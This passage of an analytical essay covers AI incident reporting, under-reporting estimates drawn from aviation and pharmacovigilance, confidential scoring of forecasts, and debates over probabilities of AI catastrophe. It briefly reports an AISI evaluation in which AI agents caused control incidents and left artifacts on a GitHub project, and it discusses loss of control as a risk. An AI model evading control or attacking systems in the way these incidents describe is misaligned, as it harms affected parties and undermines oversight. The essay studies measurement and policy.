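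It is also unclear how much of the information outsiders would see. In its practices, NIST asks companies to share incidents and near misses with its AI centre, CAISSI, and with the National Security Agency. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Incident reports to CAISSI might improve the government's own estimates, but they would not help outside assessors unless CAISSI started publishing again.

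### What pilots and doctors leave out

Aviation has half a century of experience with confidential reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

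The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system the following year. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the organisation that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to its public database. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

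NASA warns that the reports are not a random sample. If pilots file 800 reports of flying at the wrong altitude, analysts can conclude that this happened at least about 800 times, but they cannot tell how many more times it happened. The protection probably distorts the sample, since a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller noticed than a hazard that broke no rule. The reports are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, and a confidential system for AI would have the same weakness.

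In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for adverse drug reactions and checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Even this evidence would correct a count only roughly. If doctors report three cases of a reaction and the median share unreported applies, there were about 50 cases. The ends of the middle range give estimates of 17 and 150. Doctors did not reliably report even serious reactions. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95% even for serious ones.

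Researchers could measure under-reporting of AI incidents in the same way. They would thoroughly search the logs from a random sample of runs or deployments and check how many of the incidents they found had already appeared in reports. AISI searched the logs of its 122 runs thoroughly and is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Researchers would need developers' permission to search their logs this way, unless a law required developers to allow it.

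### Secrecy or disclosure?

A detailed account of an attack may help someone repeat it, especially if the victim has not yet fixed the weakness. This is a good reason to delay publication, but rarely a reason to withhold the account permanently. Before publishing its account, AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

Companies also worry that a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit. National Law Review suggests that they run investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. This is sensible for a company, but it can make the findings harder to share. Fear of punishment may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it doesn't apply to a developer that never searches its logs. The task force's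 warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" gives companies a reason to report known incidents quickly, but not to look for others.

The best argument for confidentiality is probably that it makes people more candid. In aviation, for example, pilots admit mistakes to NASA that they would be unlikely to admit in public. But a large AI developer has more influence over what the public learns about AI than an individual pilot has over what the public learns about air safety. The public will learn of an airliner crash however little the pilot says, but an AI company may be the only one that knows about an incident.

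The same history is part of the case for disclosure, because United's private warning did not protect TWA's passengers. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Publication also lets outsiders check whether the record is complete. According to CNA, some AI companies disclosed incidents only after independent researchers had found them.

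Incident reports can give assessors what they need for calibration and still keep much of the confidentiality. The arguments for secrecy mainly concern names, technical details and admissions of fault, whereas assessors need counts, dates and methods of detection. Exposure is harder to publish because it shows how heavily a company uses its models, which competitors would like to know, but a rounded figure would usually be enough. If AISI had reported "about 100 runs" instead of 122, the estimated rate would have been 10% instead of 8%, a small change compared with an interval of 4% to 15%.

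### Publishing totals and protecting those who report

Regulators could publish totals across all developers, as California plans to do. This protects individual companies but makes it harder to tell their systems apart. For example, AISI's combined rate of 8% is less than half the observed rate for Mythos 5 and nearly three times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Totals protect companies less when few of them report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figures to learn the other's.

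A government could also offer a safe harbour, which limits the penalties for companies that report promptly. GovAI recommends pilot schemes. In November 2026, the US task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, but accounts differ about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes the relief as a way to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

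Protecting a hospital that suffers an attack may reveal more attacks, but it does not make it safer for a developer to admit that its model was responsible. A safe harbour for developers could also give them less reason to prevent incidents, which may be why aviation excludes accidents and crimes from the protection it gives to people who report.

A successful safe harbour would also raise the number of reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Analysts would need to treat the years before and after its introduction separately, or measure how much reporting had improved.

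### Scoring forecasts in confidence

A trusted body could score forecasts against confidential outcomes and publish only the scores. It might work like this:

1. A developer gives the body access to its incident records and to a random sample of its logs.
2. The body writes precise questions, such as "Will this model cause more than five control incidents per 10,000 internal runs next quarter?"
3. The developer's safety team, outside evaluators and independent forecasters each submit probabilities before the quarter begins.
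4. The body establishes the answers, checking the sampled logs as well as the developer's own records.
5. It publishes each group's average score, the number of questions and the score of a simple rule, but not the answers.

Comparing the safety team's scores with those of outsiders would show how much the confidential information improves judgement. If outsiders scored nearly as well, they could make reasonable judgements from public evidence. If they scored much worse, public debate about the risk would be missing important information.

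Scores can reveal secrets, however. If a forecaster gave one event a 10% chance and receives a Brier score of 0.81, she knows that it happened. Averages over many questions can also reveal too much. Suppose she answered 5% to all 40 questions about incidents and learns that her average score is 0.0475. Only one number of incidents gives that score:

(2 × 0.95² + 38 × 0.05²) / 40 = 0.0475

She now knows that there were exactly two. The body could prevent this by publishing only group averages and keeping the individual forecasts sealed, but each forecaster would then get little feedback on her own forecasts. A Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so the body would also have to tell each group this, which would reveal a little more about the outcomes.

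If the body checked only a small sample of the logs, it and the developer could both still miss rare incidents. The safety team might then get good scores because it overlooked the same things as the scorers.

Intelligence agencies have done something similar with the classified US prediction market. Its scorers could use secret reporting to resolve questions, and researchers later published overall results without revealing the secrets. No AI developer has publicly adopted such a scheme, though some of the organisations it would need are appearing. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee overseeing compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

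An auditor with access to incident records could also score forecasts. But the developer would be paying the auditor and might not want a poor score published, so the developer would have to agree before the first forecast that the auditor could publish every result.

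## Should experts give probabilities of AI catastrophe at all?

A trusted body with access to a developer's records could score forecasts of incidents, but nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction. Some researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should therefore ignore such forecasts. They don't mind researchers producing these estimates or companies using them, but they oppose basing public policy on them because a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. For example, if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, the people who lost out could fairly ask how the estimate was produced.

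Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record. They argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that choosing the class always takes some judgement, but the choice matters more for some events than for others. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, a forecaster could have chosen failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions as the reference class. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and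 accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute chose participants for their disagreement about AI. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the concerned group was swayed by cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Both groups had a precedent, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

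The objection is weaker for smaller catastrophes. The 272 experts in the Delphi study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a cyberattack could conceivably cause losses that large. Lohn points out that cyber intrusions are common enough for researchers to collect statistics on them. A forecast of a $100 billion attack would still be an extrapolation, but it could be based on those statistics.

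A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear weapons tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when computers will match the human brain, based on guesses about how much computation the brain does. Even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the resulting system. The step-by-step risk models of AI misuse are a partial theory, but nothing comparable exists for loss of control.

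### Can a forecasting record validate an estimate of a rare event?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill in forecasting ordinary events gives little reason to trust someone's forecast of AI extinction. Similarly, they would not believe a skilled election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. They also argue that forecasters' scores cannot be used to identify someone who exaggerates very small risks.

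To show this, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable.

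That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events, and luck on the other questions hides the difference. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. If all the questions concerned events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer to detect. By the rule of three, about 300 independent one-in-a-million events would almost certainly be enough to discredit someone who gave each a 1% chance.

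But nobody has 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe. A forecaster's record on bridge collapses and bank failures could prove that she handles small probabilities well without showing that she knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. The argument about forecasting records therefore depends mainly on the lack of a reference class, and on that point it is strong.

Later evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mixed. They wrote that if anyone's estimates of AI risk deserved some trust, the forecasting specialists' did, rather than the AI experts'. The tournament's results have since shown that the AI experts did better at forecasting AI progress. But participants' accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

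Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, which could make their estimates of the risk too low. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons for underestimation because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That principle is about how governments should act and is not evidence about the size of the risk.

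### The probability behind a decision

Karger and colleagues had answered part of this argument two years earlier. Philip Tetlock, a co-author, had tried in 2013 to write a joint paper with Nassim Taleb, known for his work on unpredictable extreme events. They never finished it, partly because Tetlock did not accept "anti-fragility", or strengthening institutions against large shocks, as an alternative to estimating probabilities. Such protection is extremely expensive, so a government has to choose which shocks to prepare for. Karger and colleagues argue that this choice requires at least a tacit judgement of how likely each shock is.

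In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that participants in congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state their starting belief, so others cannot tell how far they disagree with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports giving probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They take this as proof that people interpret numbers too differently for them to be useful. But without the 15%, her listeners might have assumed that "techno-optimist" meant a far lower probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say her figure was about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%. They could hardly have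 expressed this disagreement as clearly without numbers.

They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a comparison of two probabilities. In a comment under their essay, a reader asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

The reply is weaker against the central objection. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster. If it cares only about expected costs, it is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 0.1%. But the officials may have no idea whether the chance is 0.09% or 0.00009%. Writing down "0.05%" would make their assumption easier to criticise but no better founded.

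Shorter-run forecasts can be scored, and the two sides largely agree about them. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful if the outcomes are unambiguous. Karger and colleagues cite simulations by Millner and Heyen in which policymakers could replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones with acceptable losses, provided they could adjust their decisions as new data arrived. This is a good reason to rely less on estimates for 2100. Relying on short-run forecasts would not help with a catastrophe that arrived without warning or left no chance to adjust.

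### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes supplementing or replacing the single probability with two measures from the theory of evidence, a branch of mathematics. An expert would report Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

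His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

| Measure | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | One side of six certainly has a star | 1/6 (17%) |
| Plausibility | Four sides of six have a star or might have one | 4/6 (67%) |
| Probability | One of the three sides seen has a star | 1/3 (33%) |

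Giving a probability of 1/3 means assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen side equally likely to be blank or starred would say 5/12, or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility do not require either assumption.

Lohn divides an expert's view of AI catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). The table shows how the same probability of 0.25 can come from very different amounts of evidence. The top and bottom rows are Lohn's examples.

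| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert in the top row has all the information she needs and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. An expert in the bottom row knows almost nothing and can neither support the claim nor rule it out. A government might reasonably prepare for the danger in the first case but pay for more research in the second.

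Lohn chose 0.25 to match the figure he gives for the concerned group's estimate, although *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports 20%. He points out that the concerned group and the sceptics could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics saw much stronger evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked either group about it, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

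The probability in the bottom row depends heavily on the formula, which bases it entirely on the 0.4% of the question that the expert claims to know about. If she divided her ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, as in the 5/12 answer for the die, her probability would be about 50%. This supports Lohn's complaint that a single number can conceal how little an expert knows.

C and N are also much harder to find for AI than for a die, whose sides anyone can count. Lohn accepts that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The result can also depend on what experts mean by the probability they don't assign to catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, higher than either expert's, because each adds evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against. If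 the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging for experts who are not independent, such as those who have read the same papers.

Policymakers can get much of the benefit without these calculations. Lohn advises them to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

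### Could a range be calibrated?

Seed questions can test an expert's ranges for quantities, such as the cost of a cyberattack, by checking whether the true value falls inside the range. A range for a probability, such as 1% to 10%, is harder to check because we can observe only whether the event happens, not how probable it was.

An analyst could instead check a group of events. If an assessor gives each of many events a chance between 1% and 10%, the share that happen should also lie between 1% and 10%, allowing for luck. Suppose outside testers get past the safeguards of 40 out of 200 AI systems, or 20%. Four assessors had each given one range for all the systems:

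| Range | Contains the observed 20%? | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | No | Misleading |
| 15% to 25% | Yes | High |
| 5% to 60% | Yes | Low |
| 0% to 100% | Yes | None |

An assessor who gives a range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong, so a fair test would also have to reward narrow ranges, as Cooke's information score does for quantities. But if the reward is too large, it will lead assessors who know very little to claim to know more than they do.

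Ordinary scoring rules avoid the problem by requiring one number. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster's belief about AI risk is usually a wide range, and that such rules encourage her to report its mean. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 3.7%, nearly four times the median of 1%. They suggest the median may be closer to what people understand by her true belief. For a decision based on expected losses, 3.7% is the right figure, but readers should still know that most of it comes from a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%.

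Analysts could test Belief and Plausibility in the same way, by checking whether the share of events that happen lies between the two. But Lohn warns that the two figures are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined conflicting evidence. Checking how well experts judge the reliability of their evidence might be a more promising test. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This justifies 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable accusation isn't evidence either way. If a court rated many witnesses as 80% reliable, someone could later check whether about 80% of them were reliable. Similarly, a safety assessor could state how reliable she considers each type of evaluation, and organisers could compare her ratings with what people later learned about the systems.

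That would test her judgement of the evidence but not her Belief in a catastrophe. Lohn does not know whether Belief and Plausibility would be more accurate than probabilities. Analysts have more practice with probabilities, but they may find it easier to judge whether a source is reliable than whether its claims are true. Lohn mainly wants clearer communication, so the lack of an accuracy test matters less for his proposal than it would for a forecasting method.

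### When a range is enough to decide

Suppose a developer's experts put the chance that a new model causes a $500 million incident at between 1% and 10%. The developer could halve the risk either by installing extra monitoring, which would cost $1 million, or by delaying the release, which would cost $10 million. The table compares each measure with doing nothing.

| | Extra monitoring | Delay |
|---|---|---|
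| Cost | $1 million | $10 million |
| Worthwhile if the risk is above | 0.4% | 4% |
| Net benefit if the risk is 1% | $1.5 million | −$7.5 million |
| Net benefit if the risk is 10% | $24 million | $15 million |

Monitoring is worth buying at every probability in the experts' range of 1% to 10%, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. A range of 0% to 100% would not have been enough to decide, because it includes risks below 0.4%, at which monitoring is not worth buying.

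The range does not settle whether to delay, because the 4% threshold lies inside it. A manager who assumes the worst would delay, while one who wants proof that a delay is worthwhile at every value in the range would release the model. A manager could instead use the average, but that depends on how likely each value is. If every value from 1% to 10% is equally likely, the mean is 5.5% and the developer should delay. If every doubling is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 5% and 10%, the mean is 3.9% and the developer should release the model. An expert who gives only the range leaves the choice of how to interpret it to a manager who probably knows less about the risk than she does.

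Karger and colleagues think experts should report what they believe and let policymakers decide how cautious to be. They disagree with scholars who want scoring rules that punish underestimates of catastrophic risk more than overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof also belongs in the policy decision, since it concerns how to act on an estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Some forms of monitoring would qualify if they also caught ordinary fraud. But the advice rules out any measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is high, so in those cases it favours the lower estimates.

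For the largest catastrophes, people may be divided over which measures would reduce the risk rather than over how large it is. If a disaster would kill a billion people, a 0.12% chance of it means 1.2 million expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 200 million. A measure that reliably cut the risk by a tenth would save 120,000 expected lives even at the sceptics' figure of 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of arithmetic because a huge loss can make almost any made-up probability seem to justify drastic action. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, while supporters of restrictions expect them to reduce it. As long as experts disagree about that, knowing the exact probability of catastrophe would not be enough for a government to decide whether to impose them.
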